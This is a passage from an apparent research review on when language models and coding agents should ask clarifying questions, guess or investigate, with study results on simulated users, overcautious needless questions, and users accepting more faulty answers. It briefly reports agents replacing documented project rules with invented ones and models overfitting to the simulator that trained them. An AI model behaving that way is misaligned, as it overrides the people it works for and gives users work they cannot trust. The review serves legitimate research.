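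The reward ignores the user's effort, so a long question that covers the whole checklist earns the most, however tedious it is to answer. Because the same model played the user, gave the rewards and scored AskBench, part of the gain may also reflect habits that suit that model. A second version, trained to correct false claims, went from 65.3% to 99.2% on complete medical exam questions with no conversation, surpassing Gemini 2.5 Pro's 94.3%. Practice at questioning users can hardly explain such a jump, so something else in the training or the grading probably contributed.

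### A full case: recovering hidden details of a picture

Pranav M R and colleagues (October 2026) combined these ideas and tested the result on people. They started with long written descriptions of photographs. A language model split each description into separate details, each with a yes-or-no check such as "Is the background a blue sky?" The researchers kept 479 descriptions with at least 20 details and set aside 78 of them for testing.

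They then hid between 1 and 15 details, favouring the important ones, and had a model rewrite the rest as a natural request. One request describes a yellow, diamond-shaped caution sign on a pole, with two birds on a light pole nearby. It leaves out that the sign shows a black horse and buggy facing right, that the sign is weathered, and that the sky is blue.

The model in training, Qwen3-8B, sees only the request. It may ask one question for each hidden detail. A simulated user, played by Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, has the complete description but must answer only what the model asks. At the end, Qwen writes its own full description of the picture, and a judge runs the checks for the hidden details. The reward is

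*r* = (number of hidden details in the final description) / (number of hidden details).

Training compares conversations about the same picture. At each step, Qwen holds 32 conversations for each of eight requests, and each conversation's score is its reward minus the average reward of its group. If the 32 conversations recover half the details on average, one that recovers three-quarters scores +0.25, and training makes its questions more likely. A detail that Qwen can guess from the request, such as a blue sky in daytime, appears in most of the 32 descriptions. It raises the average along with the individual rewards, so it adds little to any conversation's score.

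Training raised Qwen's recovery of the hidden details from 27.7% to 78.2% when it could ask questions, but left it at about 14% when it had to guess. Dai and colleagues used similar training on shopping conversations and got a far smaller gain.

The guessing test rules out two other explanations for the gain. Training could have taught Qwen what photographs usually contain, or taught it to write longer descriptions that happened to pass more checks. Either skill would also have raised its score when it guessed without asking questions. That score did not change, so the improvement must depend on the conversation. Before training, Qwen asked eight or nine questions per picture on average, but scored only 13 points higher than it did by guessing.

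Qwen learned what to ask better than it learned when to stop. The researchers fixed the number of questions during training. When they let the trained model choose how many to ask, with up to twice as many allowed, it usually asked fewer questions than there were hidden details, and recovery fell by 7 to 13 points.

### The same model with real users

For the human test, 76 people completed 456 rounds, half with the original Qwen and half with the trained version. In each round, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a prompt for an image generator, and answered Qwen's questions for as long as they liked, up to 15. The generator then produced one picture from Qwen's final description. The researchers told participants that a bonus depended on how closely the pictures matched the photographs.

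| Average per round | Original | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in similarity, final description to reference description | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Gain in similarity, generated picture to photograph | 0.009 | 0.016 |

The last two rows show how much closer the result came to the target after the questions than with the participant's prompt alone, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The trained version's questions improved the result about twice as much as the original's, and the difference held up after the researchers allowed for the number of questions and the choice of photograph. The first prompts were already detailed, with a median of 74 words, so good questions helped even when the commands were careful. But the improvements are small in absolute terms, and a similarity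 score doesn't measure whether people liked the pictures better.

The original version tended to ask about a single fact ("What color are the lanterns?"), while the trained version asked what to include in the background or the composition. People answered the trained version's questions in full sentences, in effect writing more of the specification themselves, one topic at a time.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to other uses, because the experiment covers one kind of task and one small model. It also gave participants a fixed target picture they could look at throughout, so the correct answer to each question was on the screen. Users who are still working out what they want have no such picture.

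### Where simulated users mislead

A simulated user behaves unlike a person in several ways that can spoil the training.

Simulated users are too patient. In the picture experiment, the standard simulator answered every question, while the median participant answered three. Expecting impatience to matter, the researchers trained a second version of Qwen with a simulator that could stop answering at any time. Even with impatient simulated users, this version did no better than the first, recovering 65.9% of the details against 69.1%. The impatient simulator stopped at a random point, whereas real people answered fewer questions when the questions were better, perhaps because they felt they had already conveyed what mattered.

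Simulated users often have too much information. In the study by Zhang, Knox and Choi, the simulated user had the answer to the factual question it was asking, unlike most people who type a question into a search engine. The researchers discarded any reply that contained the answer, but a reply could still narrow the possibilities. That may be why clarifying questions raised accuracy from 0.312 to 0.429 even on queries with only one answer, where the user had no ambiguity to resolve.

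A model can also learn to suit one particular simulator, which usually shows up as a drop in performance with a different one. STaR-GATE's win rate fell from 72% to 65% when Mistral 7B played the user, and to 62% with Gemma 7B. Pranav M R and colleagues checked for this more directly by having a judge examine the simulator's answers to the trained model. Only 1% of the hidden details in those answers came up unprompted. But 31% of the answers contained two or more details, even though the simulator was instructed to reveal one at a time. The model usually got these answers by asking about a topic rather than a specific property. Broad questions also worked with people, so this was probably a real skill and not merely a loophole.

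In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of simulator matters. They trained copies of the same 3-billion-parameter assistant with the same reward and changed only the simulated user. One simulator was an ordinary language model prompted to play a person, as in most of the work above. Another was trained on real messages from WildChat, a large collection of conversations between people and chatbots. Then 283 people wrote texts with two assistants side by side and picked the better reply at each turn.

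People chose the assistant trained with the role-playing model over the untrained one 50.6% of the time, no better than chance, and the assistant trained with the realistic simulator 58.1% of the time. When tested with the role-playing model it had trained with, the first assistant's score rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But it scored 72.9 with the realistic simulator, compared with 82.5 for the assistant trained with that simulator. Using a larger role-playing model didn't help. Suh and colleagues suggest that a larger model writes more fluently without becoming more like a person.

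That study concerns writing help in general, not clarifying questions, and role-playing simulators don't always fail. Both CollabLLM and the picture experiment used one, and in the tests described earlier, people did better with the trained model. The picture experiment may have been less vulnerable because its simulator only had to supply facts and its reward counted the facts recovered. Suh and colleagues based the reward on a language model's overall impression of the conversation, so the simulated user's manner probably mattered more. Success with the simulator used for training is weak evidence until the model has also been tested with people, or at least with a different simulator.

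### What happens to clear requests

Training a model to ask more clarifying questions can also make it ask them when people have already said what they want. Two of the studies measured this.

| Training | Asks when the request is unclear | Answers directly when it is clear |
|---|---|---|
| CollabLLM: before | 16.3% | 90.4% |
| CollabLLM: after | 52.8% | 72.3% |
| Zhao and colleagues: before | 64.7% | 100% |
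| Zhao and colleagues: trained on missing details | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues: trained on false claims | 100% | 50.0% |

The CollabLLM figures come from questions about short passages, a task the model had not trained on. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how common unclear requests are, because when they are rare, a model trained this way can add more needless questions than useful ones. If 10 requests in 100 are unclear, the trained model asks for clarification on about four more of them than before, but also asks about 16 more needless questions. If 50 are unclear, it asks for clarification on about 18 more and asks nine more needless questions.

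The figures from Zhao and colleagues look worse, but all the scores for clear requests are multiples of one-eighth, which suggests that the test contained only about eight of them. Still, one would expect the training to produce unnecessary questions. The training requests were missing something or contained a false claim, and the reward for answering straight away was always −2, so the model had no chance to learn that some requests need no question. Zhao and colleagues regard the extra questions as a secondary drawback that developers could tune. Berant and colleagues' assistant, whose reward penalized questions, also asked them in response to about a fifth to a quarter of clear requests.

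Besides asking needless questions, a model trained to ask might become worse at carrying out instructions. The evidence on this is thin and mixed. Training Zhao and colleagues' model on missing details raised its score on complete mathematics problems from 76% to 78%, while training on false claims lowered it to 72%. In the study by Suh and colleagues, training with the realistic simulator didn't significantly change how well the assistant kept to a required length or format, but some participants preferred the untrained assistant when they wanted something short and to the point.

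### Training the same model both ways

A fair comparison of asking and obeying would require training two copies of a model on the same data, one to ask and one to act on the request as it stands, and then giving both to the same users. None of the studies in this section does that. Most compare a model before and after training, which mixes the benefit of asking with the benefit of extra training.

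Zhang, Knox and Choi come closest to a direct comparison. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 to answer directly and another to ask first, using the same queries and lists of answers. Before any training on outcomes, the direct version scored 0.248 and the asking version 0.315. But the setup favoured asking, because the asking version had a separate model to write its final answers and got help from a simulated user who knew the answer. The score also did not account for the extra turn.

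The picture experiment leaves a similar gap. The models it tested without questions had never been trained to guess missing details. A fairer comparison would use a copy of Qwen trained on the same descriptions, with the same reward, but without the ability to ask questions. This copy would probably still do poorly on pictures, since nothing about a yellow caution sign reveals that it shows a horse and buggy. For requests where most people want much the same thing, such as the usual layout of a business letter, training a model to guess might provide much of the benefit of asking questions without requiring the user to answer any.

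## Long tasks: asking, assuming or investigating

A person using an image generator sees a wrong picture at once, but a coding agent may work for hours before anyone looks at the result, and by then much of the work may rest on one early misreading. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent preparing a quarterly report that spends 30 actions building a table before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. A question at the second action could have saved that work.

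They express the rising cost as a limit on what a late answer can be worth. Let *V* be the value of the answer at the start of the job, and *C* the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing information. The answer is then worth at most

*V* × (1 − *C*).

If 70% of the actions so far depend on the type of quarter, the answer has lost at least 70% of its value. This assumes that the agent can't undo those actions, which is true of a sent email or a paid deposit. The assumption is too pessimistic for a table or a program, which the agent can rebuild, losing only time. The experiments below measure repeated work and failed tests, not irreversible harm.

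Long tasks also involve more assumptions, and one wrong assumption can spoil the whole result. If a task depends on five independent assumptions and each has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 33%.

### Software issues with the details removed

Researchers mostly study long tasks in software, where automatic tests can check the result. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used 500 real bug reports and feature requests from SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark built from public Python projects. GPT-4o rewrote each issue as a short summary. Coding agents then worked from the full issue, the summary alone, or the summary with a chance to question a simulated user who had the full issue. A fair comparison needs a fourth condition, literal execution, which is missing here because the agents were free to guess what the summary left out.

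All six models fixed significantly more issues when they could ask questions, and significantly more again when they had the full issue. With questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on full issues, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 up to 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. These percentages overstate what the questions contributed, because the models could fix some issues from the summary alone.

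The design also makes guessing look worse than it would in practice. The researchers told GPT-4o to make the summaries too abstract for a coding agent to solve, but people who write vague issues often include an error message or some code. The simulated user also knew which files needed changing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 fixed 59.5% of issues when it obtained that information and 37.9% when it did not. The gap was smaller for the stronger Claude Sonnet 4, at 67.2% and 60.8%, probably because it could usually find the files itself.

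The instructions in that experiment required the agents to ask. A second experiment gave them either a full issue or a summary and let them decide whether to ask. When told to ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44% of the summaries and asked needlessly about 8% of the full issues. When told that its success depended on having every detail, those rates fell to 18% and 3%. Qwen 3 Coder asked nothing under any of the wordings. Llama 3.1, when encouraged to ask, did so for more than 90% of the full issues. These models date from 2024 and 2025.

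Later studies focus on this decision. *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) leaves it to the model, but *CONTRA* (2026) reports that models left to decide often miss necessary questions. CONTRA instead searches broadly for possible questions, then filters out the unnecessary ones. With a limit of five questions, it balanced missed and needless questions better than Ask or Assume did for all four coding agents tested. Gulati and colleagues report that HiL-Bench, a 2026 benchmark, penalises both errors. Some of its tasks contain contradictory specifications that the agent needs a person to resolve.

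### Building software for a client

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on bigger jobs. It used 100 tasks based on real commissions from the freelance site Upwork, each of which paid at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request and some project files, then questions a simulated client who knows the full requirements. It can ask any number of questions but has to finish asking before it writes any code. A task counts as a success only if the software passes every acceptance test.

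GPT-6 Astra completed the most tasks (67%), followed by Claude Opus 5 (63%) and Claude Fable 5.1 (60%). The researchers also ran two cheaper models without any questions and with the complete requirements.

| Model | No questions | Questions first | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions closed 62% of the gap for GPT-5.6 Luna and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. The models failed at least a quarter of the tasks even with complete requirements, so no question could have helped with those.

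The very low scores without questions partly reflect how the tests work. The tests run the software in a particular way and require particular inputs and outputs, and the agent has to learn some of these details from the client. A sensible program can therefore fail because it takes its input in a different form. A real client might accept that program or ask for a small change.

Most of the remaining gap seems to come from questions the agents never asked. When they stopped asking, the nine models had on average obtained full details of only 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the request and files. Misunderstanding was less common. When the researchers quizzed a separate copy of each agent on the requirements, it was wrong on 3% to 6% of those the client had fully explained.

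An agent can also understand a requirement and still get the code wrong. In one task, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly explained that malformed data should cause an error and that valid but empty data should give an empty result. But its program converted an invalid empty input into a valid one and reported no error.

The simulated client's answers were more reliable than they would be in most real projects, because a second AI system reviewed each one before the agent saw it. The reviewer sent back 561 of 4,418 answers, and revision corrected about 260 of them. Without this check, the client would have given the agents wrong answers to at least 6% of their questions.

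### Fewer and better questions

A developer could train an agent to close more of this gap. Rewarding the agent for whether the final software works would require a full run of a coding agent for each set of practice questions, which takes far more computation than finishing a short conversation. To reduce that computation, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, identified which properties make a question useful and rewarded a small model for asking questions with those properties. The small model only asks questions, and a separate agent writes the code.

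To find out what information matters, the researchers removed different kinds of detail from SWE-Bench issues and ran a coding agent on 700 of the shortened versions. Its success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. Removing error messages and similar evidence seemed to hurt most, but the estimates were too uncertain to rank the kinds of detail with confidence. The researchers also compared questions that the full issue could answer with questions it couldn't. Users can respond to "Share the stack trace" by copying a few lines, but few could answer "What is the middleware execution order?"

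The reward for a set of questions is the average of four scores:

¼ × (new + varied + answerable + important).

The first three criteria are the shares of questions that the summary doesn't already answer, that aren't generic or repetitive, and that the full issue can answer. The fourth is the average importance of the information requested. A set of questions that does badly on an early criterion earns nothing, so easily answered questions can't make up for ones the user has already answered.

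The researchers tested the trained model, called CLARITI, on 250 issues with the same coding agent throughout.

| Who asked the questions | Issues fixed | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full issue | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI recovered three-quarters of what the agent had lost. It beat GPT-5 by only three issues, so its main advantage is that it asked 41% fewer questions. But the full issue contained answers to only about 37% of either model's questions, and a real user would have puzzled over many of the others.

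Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig argue that unanswerable questions harm the coding agent, because its success rate fell to 24.4% when they left answerability out of the reward. Their other results make this doubtful. The share of answerable questions dropped only from 37% to 34%, and GPT-5 Nano had the same low share but helped the agent fix 29.6% of the issues.

### When an answer still helps

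In all these experiments except *Ambig-SWE*, the agents asked their questions before writing any code. To test how much a later answer helps, Gulati and colleagues gave agents 84 incomplete task descriptions and supplied the missing information partway through. They sent it in a message such as "By the way, I should have mentioned..." after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions the agent normally needed with full instructions. The agents couldn't ask for it. The table shows the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded.

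| Missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% | From the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use: the goal | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| Tool use: which data to use | 33% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 57% |
| Code repair: the goal | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Code repair: which data to use | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 83% |
| Code repair: a rule or limit | 56% | 81% | 74% | 68% | 81% |

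In the tool-use tasks, which took only 6 to 20 actions, agents needed to know the goal almost immediately. Learning it late did much less harm in code repair, probably because an agent can go back and change a file. The paper's abstract states that an answer after the halfway point is worse than none, but in code repair even an answer 90% of the way through was clearly better than none. The strongest support for the claim is one tool-use result, 25% against 33%, which comes from just 28 combinations of task and model. Chance affects results from samples this small. For example, agents repairing code did better when they learned which data to use 10% of the way through than when they knew it from the start, which is hard to explain otherwise.

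A third set of tasks, simulated office work, was so difficult that agents rarely succeeded even with full instructions, but it shows how wasted effort builds up. When the missing information arrived 10% of the way through a task, the agents had taken no actions that a fully informed agent would have avoided. When it arrived 90% of the way through, 22% of their actions were of this kind. Some of those actions were useful exploration, so less than 22% was wasted.

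When models could choose when to ask during the office tasks, they asked late or not at all. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of its sessions, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

The SWE-Clar experiments are stronger evidence for asking early. When Li and colleagues let agents question the client during coding as well as before it, GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate fell from 49% to 26%, and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 39% to 13%. This is surprising because an agent that may ask at any time can still ask everything before coding. Both models also did worse on the quiz about the requirements. The researchers suggest that the agents mixed up old assumptions with newer answers as they switched between talking and coding.

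Real clients can't always state every requirement at the start. In the Upwork conversations behind these tasks, clients revealed about 69% of the requirements missing from their first request within the first quarter of the exchange, and the rest later. An agent that refuses to reopen the discussion would miss the later ones. The results therefore suggest that agents should ask early and stay in contact to track later changes.

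A model can look around before asking and still ask early. In *Ambig-SWE*, the two Claude Sonnet models usually explored the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. They asked about four questions per issue, compared with six for Qwen 3 Coder, and Claude Sonnet 4 learned nearly as much as Qwen did. DeepSeek-V2 asked straight away, often about technical details that the user didn't know.

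### When the user doesn't know the answer

The simulated users in these studies knew nearly everything the agent needed. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines requests from people who have misunderstood their own problem. In its main example, an online checkout keeps timing out, and the owner tells the agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". The logs show that the payment usually went through and only the confirmation was lost. An agent that follows the instruction will charge customers twice.

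A clarifying question might not prevent this. If the agent asks whether it should retry after a timeout, the owner will say yes, because the owner hasn't noticed the completed payments either. The agent has to read the logs. It can then write code that checks whether a payment went through before retrying it.

Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks of this kind, 40 in software engineering and 24 in research. Each has five requirements that the agent could discover from the project's files and records or by running experiments. The owner's request covers none of the five in 39% of the tasks, one in 50% and two in 11%. When the agent delivers work that fails, a simulated owner describes one visible consequence, such as an order charged twice, and asks for a correction. The agent can deliver up to four times.

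The researchers compared three setups. The first told the agent to treat the owner's words as the complete specification and infer nothing more. The second told it to treat them as evidence, inspect the project and decide for itself what the work required. The third used the same prompt as the second but gave the agent all five requirements. The table shows how often five of the eight leading models met every requirement.

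| Model | Literal, first delivery | Evidence, first delivery | Evidence, up to four deliveries | Full requirements, first delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% | 64.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.1% | 21.9% | 59.4% | 75.0% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 10.9% | 28.1% | 62.5% | 81.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 18.8% | 25.0% | 60.9% | 81.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 9.4% | 10.9% | 31.3% | 78.1% |

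Even when told to investigate, all eight models scored 53 to 67 percentage points lower than when they were given the full requirements. Compared with obeying, investigating still raised the share of requirements met at the first delivery by 16 to 34 points, but it raised the share of tasks completed in full by only 2 to 19 points. The literal agents were stricter than ordinary assistants because their instructions forbade them to infer requirements even from the project's own documentation, so the benefit over normal instruction following is probably smaller.

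Agents told to treat the request as evidence could also ask the owner questions, but Liu and colleagues don't report how often the agents did so or whether it helped. The simulated owner answers from the same partial understanding that produced the request. If a question goes beyond that understanding, the owner says it doesn't know and tells the agent to look in the project.

In a further experiment, the researchers had three models investigate and write a plan before changing anything, and told them to ask the owner clarifying questions instead of making large assumptions. None of the three completed more tasks at the first delivery, and two completed fewer. The share of requirements Kimi K3 met fell from 69% to 55%. The agents often stopped exploring too soon and then carried out an incomplete plan. The planning stage also changed how they worked, so the experiment can't isolate the effect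 of the questions.

The owner's complaints after a failed delivery were more useful. By the next delivery, the leading models had fixed between 37% and 59% of the problems the owner reported, but no more than 18% of the requirements nobody had mentioned. Investigation could replace much of this feedback, which in the checkout example would come from customers who had paid twice. For all eight models, an investigating agent met about as many requirements at its first delivery as a literal agent did after up to four deliveries. GPT-5.6 Sol met 49% either way, and MiMo-v2.6-Pro about 69%.

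Many agents failed even though they had access to the relevant evidence. Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts by the eight leading models and four smaller ones. In 25, the agent replaced a rule documented in the project with one it had made up. In 21, it left an error unfixed after running a check that displayed it. In 11, it fixed the case the owner had reported but not the general fault that caused it, and in 10, it acted on the owner's mistaken belief even though records contradicted it.

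Agents also investigated less successfully in research tasks than in software tasks. In software, the leading models' first deliveries met 56% to 81% as many requirements as they did with full instructions, compared with 30% to 66% in research. Running a program often reveals a mistake in it, but a badly chosen control group in a study causes no error message, so the agent has to notice the problem by reading.

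### Choosing between the three

Two of these experiments favour different sources of information by design, and real jobs fall somewhere between them. In SWE-Clar, the client knows every requirement, so questions can always help, while in the tasks by Liu and colleagues, the project contains every requirement, so a thorough enough investigation always succeeds.

Liu and colleagues also looked at 100 real conversations between programmers and coding agents, which give a rough idea of how much agents could work out without asking. In 56 of them, the first instruction left out something that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, reviewers judged that the agent could have inferred 52% from what had already happened in the project, including errors and test results. The other 48% would have had to come from the user. The reviewers knew how each conversation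 turned out, which may have made some requirements look more obvious than they were at the time.

Investigating doesn't take up the user's attention, and it can reveal that a confident belief is wrong, as in the checkout example. But it takes computing time, and it can't uncover a preference that nobody has written down. The payment logs might show that some customers have paid twice, but not whether the owner wants to refund them automatically or contact them first.

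The owner can answer that question but wouldn't have thought to raise it, and the agent can ask it only because it has read the logs. Investigating therefore improves some questions and replaces others. It seems sensible for an agent to look for the facts first, then ask about whatever the project can't settle, and then start building. None of these studies directly compares this order with the alternatives, and the failed planning experiment shows that a separate investigation stage can end too early. An agent has more reason to ask before an action it can't reverse, such as issuing refunds, even when the evidence looks clear, and some developers' rules require their models to do so.

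The case for obeying is strong when the user knows what the job requires. In both experiments, the leading models did best with complete instructions, well ahead of asking questions or investigating. But a user can think an instruction is complete when it isn't, as the checkout owner did.

### Reading too much into a request

An agent that looks beyond the literal request can also infer things the user didn't mean. The tasks by Liu and colleagues hardly test for this, because an agent that meets the five requirements loses no points for unrequested changes. An owner who asked for a small fix might object if the agent rewrote half the checkout.

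In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) studied a simple form of the problem with a block-building game. An instruction such as "stack three blocks" may leave out the colour, and the natural inference is to use the same colour as the previous stack. Two speakers, Pragmatic Pia and Literal Lisa, each give 20 instructions, 12 of them incomplete. The natural inference is correct for all 12 of Pia's incomplete instructions but only four of Lisa's. After each instruction, the model sees what the speaker wanted, so it can learn which speaker the inference works for.

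The model gains 10 points for a correct structure and loses 10 for a wrong one. It can ask one question per instruction, which loses 5 points, and the answer is always right. If it thinks its guess has probability *p* of being correct, guessing is worth 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 20*p* − 10, while asking is worth 10 − 5, or 5. It should therefore ask whenever *p* is below 0.75. With Pia, the natural inference earns 10 points every time, so asking would only lose 5. With Lisa, the same inference loses 3.3 points on average, so the model should ask.

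None of the three models behaved this way. The last column in the table shows an estimate of each model's total, based on its accuracy and the number of questions it asked.

| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures | Approximate points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% | 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% | 166 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% | 225 |

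A model that built everything correctly would score 340 if it trusted Pia and questioned Lisa from the start, 280 if it asked about every incomplete instruction, and 240 if it always made the natural inference. All three models tested scored below 240. Gemini asked nearly every time a question could have been useful, but lost most of the benefit because it still built wrong structures. GPT-5.1 almost never asked, and with Lisa it sometimes abandoned the natural inference for another guess.

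GPT-5.1 and Gemini did distinguish between the speakers in their confidence ratings. In a version of the game without questions, Bila and colleagues asked the models to rate their confidence from 1 to 4 after each structure. On incomplete instructions, GPT-5.1's ratings were 0.6 points lower for Lisa than for Pia, and Gemini's were 0.28 lower. Claude's differed by only 0.1. But when they could ask questions, neither GPT-5.1 nor Gemini asked Lisa noticeably more than Pia.

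People did adjust how often they asked. In an earlier study with the same instructions, about half the participants asked at least one question, even though nobody replied. Those participants asked about 37% of Lisa's instructions and 28% of Pia's. A coding agent that works with one person for months gets the same kind of evidence every time that person corrects an assumption, and could use it to decide which of the person's omissions it can safely fill in.

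## What being questioned does to users

An assistant can learn from its user's corrections only if the user checks its work closely enough to make them. Clarifying questions may lead users to check less closely. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that people who had answered questions felt better understood, spent less time on the assistant's answer and accepted more of its mistakes.

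### An experiment with planted mistakes

The 180 participants each made three everyday decisions, such as buying earbuds, choosing an apartment or planning a night in New York. Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a stated requirement with a preference the request left open. In the smart-lock task, for example, the lock had to be installed within a week, but the request didn't specify whether the user would rather install it themselves or hire someone.

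Half the participants received an answer immediately, with the open preferences filled in at random. The other half first answered two questions about their preferences, then received an answer that followed their choices. In both groups, one of the three answers met every requirement and the other two each broke one. A faulty answer might respect the user's wish to fit the lock but include a mounting bracket that would take two weeks to arrange. The requirements stayed on the screen, so participants could find the fault by checking the answer against them. They could then accept the answer as it was, or mark the parts they wanted changed and write a request to the assistant.

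| | No questions | Two questions | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time reviewing the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds | Yes |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% | Yes |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% | Yes |
| Faulty answers where the person's request named the fault | 38% | 30% | No |
| Faulty answers where the person later reported noticing the fault | 50% | 40% | No |
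| Answers where the person opened a source | 46% | 37% | No |
| "The assistant understood" what mattered (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 | Yes |
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 | Yes |
| Felt a need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 | Yes |

The experiment shows that questions made people accept more answers. The differences in noticing and naming faults could be due to chance, so they don't show that questions made people worse at spotting faults. But both differences are in the same direction, and an experiment with 90 people in each group could easily miss a modest effect.

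With questions, acceptance rose about as much for correct answers (15 percentage points) as for faulty ones (13 points). Both groups still accepted correct answers more often than faulty ones, by 22 points without questions and 24 with them. So the questions seem to have made people more willing to accept any answer. Some of that willingness was justified, because the answers suited them better. Participants asked for changes based on personal preference in 19% of cases without questions and 11% with them.

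Ratings of trust in the assistant did not differ significantly between the groups, so a developer who surveyed users only about trust would have missed the change in their behavior.

### Faults in matters the questions had touched

The assistant asked about only two of the three parts of each decision, so Zheng and colleagues could compare faults in the parts its questions covered with faults in the part they didn't. Questioned participants accepted 60% of the answers with a fault in a covered part and 43% of those with a fault in the uncovered part. The 43% is close to the 39% for people who answered no questions. Each of the 18 planted faults appeared in a covered part as often as in an uncovered one, so the difference doesn't come from some faults being easier to see.

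Participants also named the fault less often when a question had covered that part of the decision (23% versus 37%). Both differences were significant. In the lock task, the assistant had asked who should install the lock, but not when. An answer that got the "who" right may have made the user feel that installation was settled.

Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations that their design can't separate. The exchange may signal that the assistant has dealt with a matter, as a question and reply do between people. Or users may relax when they see an answer that matches a choice they have just made. A third group, whose preferences the assistant knew without asking, would help tell these apart. Familiarity may also explain some of the time saved, since questioned participants had already thought about the options, but it doesn't readily explain why they accepted more faults.

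Participants who noticed a fault did not always act on it either. At the end of the study, the researchers explained each fault and asked whether the participant had noticed it at the time. People who said they had noticed still left the faulty paragraph unmarked in 24% of cases. Those who said they had only suspected a problem left it unmarked in 90% of cases, almost as often as those who had noticed nothing. Participants may have overstated what they noticed because the faults had just been explained to them.

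The decisions were imaginary, so people might check more carefully when their own money is at stake. But these faults were relatively easy to catch. In a pilot with 21 people, six spotted a broken requirement, but only one spotted a factual error that contradicted the answer's sources.

### What the extra acceptance costs

Calculations of when to ask usually leave this effect out. In the model in *When to Ask a Question* (2026), for example, the user's benefit depends on how many questions they answer and how closely the result fits their preferences. A fuller calculation would also subtract the expected loss from faults that get past the user:

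(share of answers with a fault) × (chance that the user accepts a faulty answer) × (loss if they do).

Asking questions raised the middle term from 0.39 to 0.52, so it would have to cut the share of faulty answers by a quarter to keep the expected loss the same (0.39/0.52 = 0.75). The experiment can't show whether asking does this, because the researchers fixed that share at two-thirds in both groups. Asking about preferences can prevent wrong guesses about them, but it does little to stop a model from ignoring a requirement the user has already stated.

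If 10 answers in 100 were faulty and people accepted answers at the rates in the experiment, asking would let through about one more faulty answer and spare users 13 or 14 revisions of correct ones. Leaving aside the effort of answering the questions, that would be worthwhile for a dinner reservation, but not for a task where one more fault is worse than about ten unneeded revisions. Real users would probably check less carefully than the participants did if they rarely met a fault, so more faults could get through whether or not the system asks questions.

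### Why people like being asked

Someone with an unexplained rash may not know which details matter, so an assistant has good reason to ask. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies at Google Research with 163 people who brought their own health questions. In the first, eight of ten people preferred an assistant that asked at least four questions before answering to one that answered immediately.

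In the largest study, 130 people tried both an assistant trained to ask questions and an ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order. In direct comparisons, they preferred the questioning assistant for its helpfulness, the relevance of its questions, and how well it tailored its answers and understood their goals. They had no clear preference on ease of use, efficiency or which assistant they would choose for a future question. The questioning assistant also displayed its answers in a separate column, which may explain part of the result.

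The researchers had added that column because people often overlooked the questions. In their second study, where the questions appeared in the middle or at the end of long answers, only one participant answered them directly. Another took them for "rhetorical questions".

Sayres and colleagues did not measure whether the health information was correct, or whether people would have noticed if it wasn't. An assistant can leave people both more satisfied and less watchful, so the study's results don't conflict with those of Zheng and colleagues, whose participants also liked being asked.

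Evidence from web search also favours asking, but more weakly. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020) found 16.6% less dissatisfaction in sessions where people used a search engine's clarification options than in its searches overall, but those people may have differed from other users or had different kinds of queries. According to *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (2024), specific questions work better than generic ones, short and ambiguous queries benefit most, and badly worded questions frustrate people.

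### Effort, fatigue and wrong answers

People will answer quite a few questions if answering helps them make progress. Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, showed people a product description, removed it, and had a program find the product by asking questions they could answer with "yes", "no" or "not sure". One version of the program used the correct answer whatever the person said, while the other relied on the person's answer.

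| | Program used correct answers | Program used people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average questions answered per product | 11.4 | 21 |
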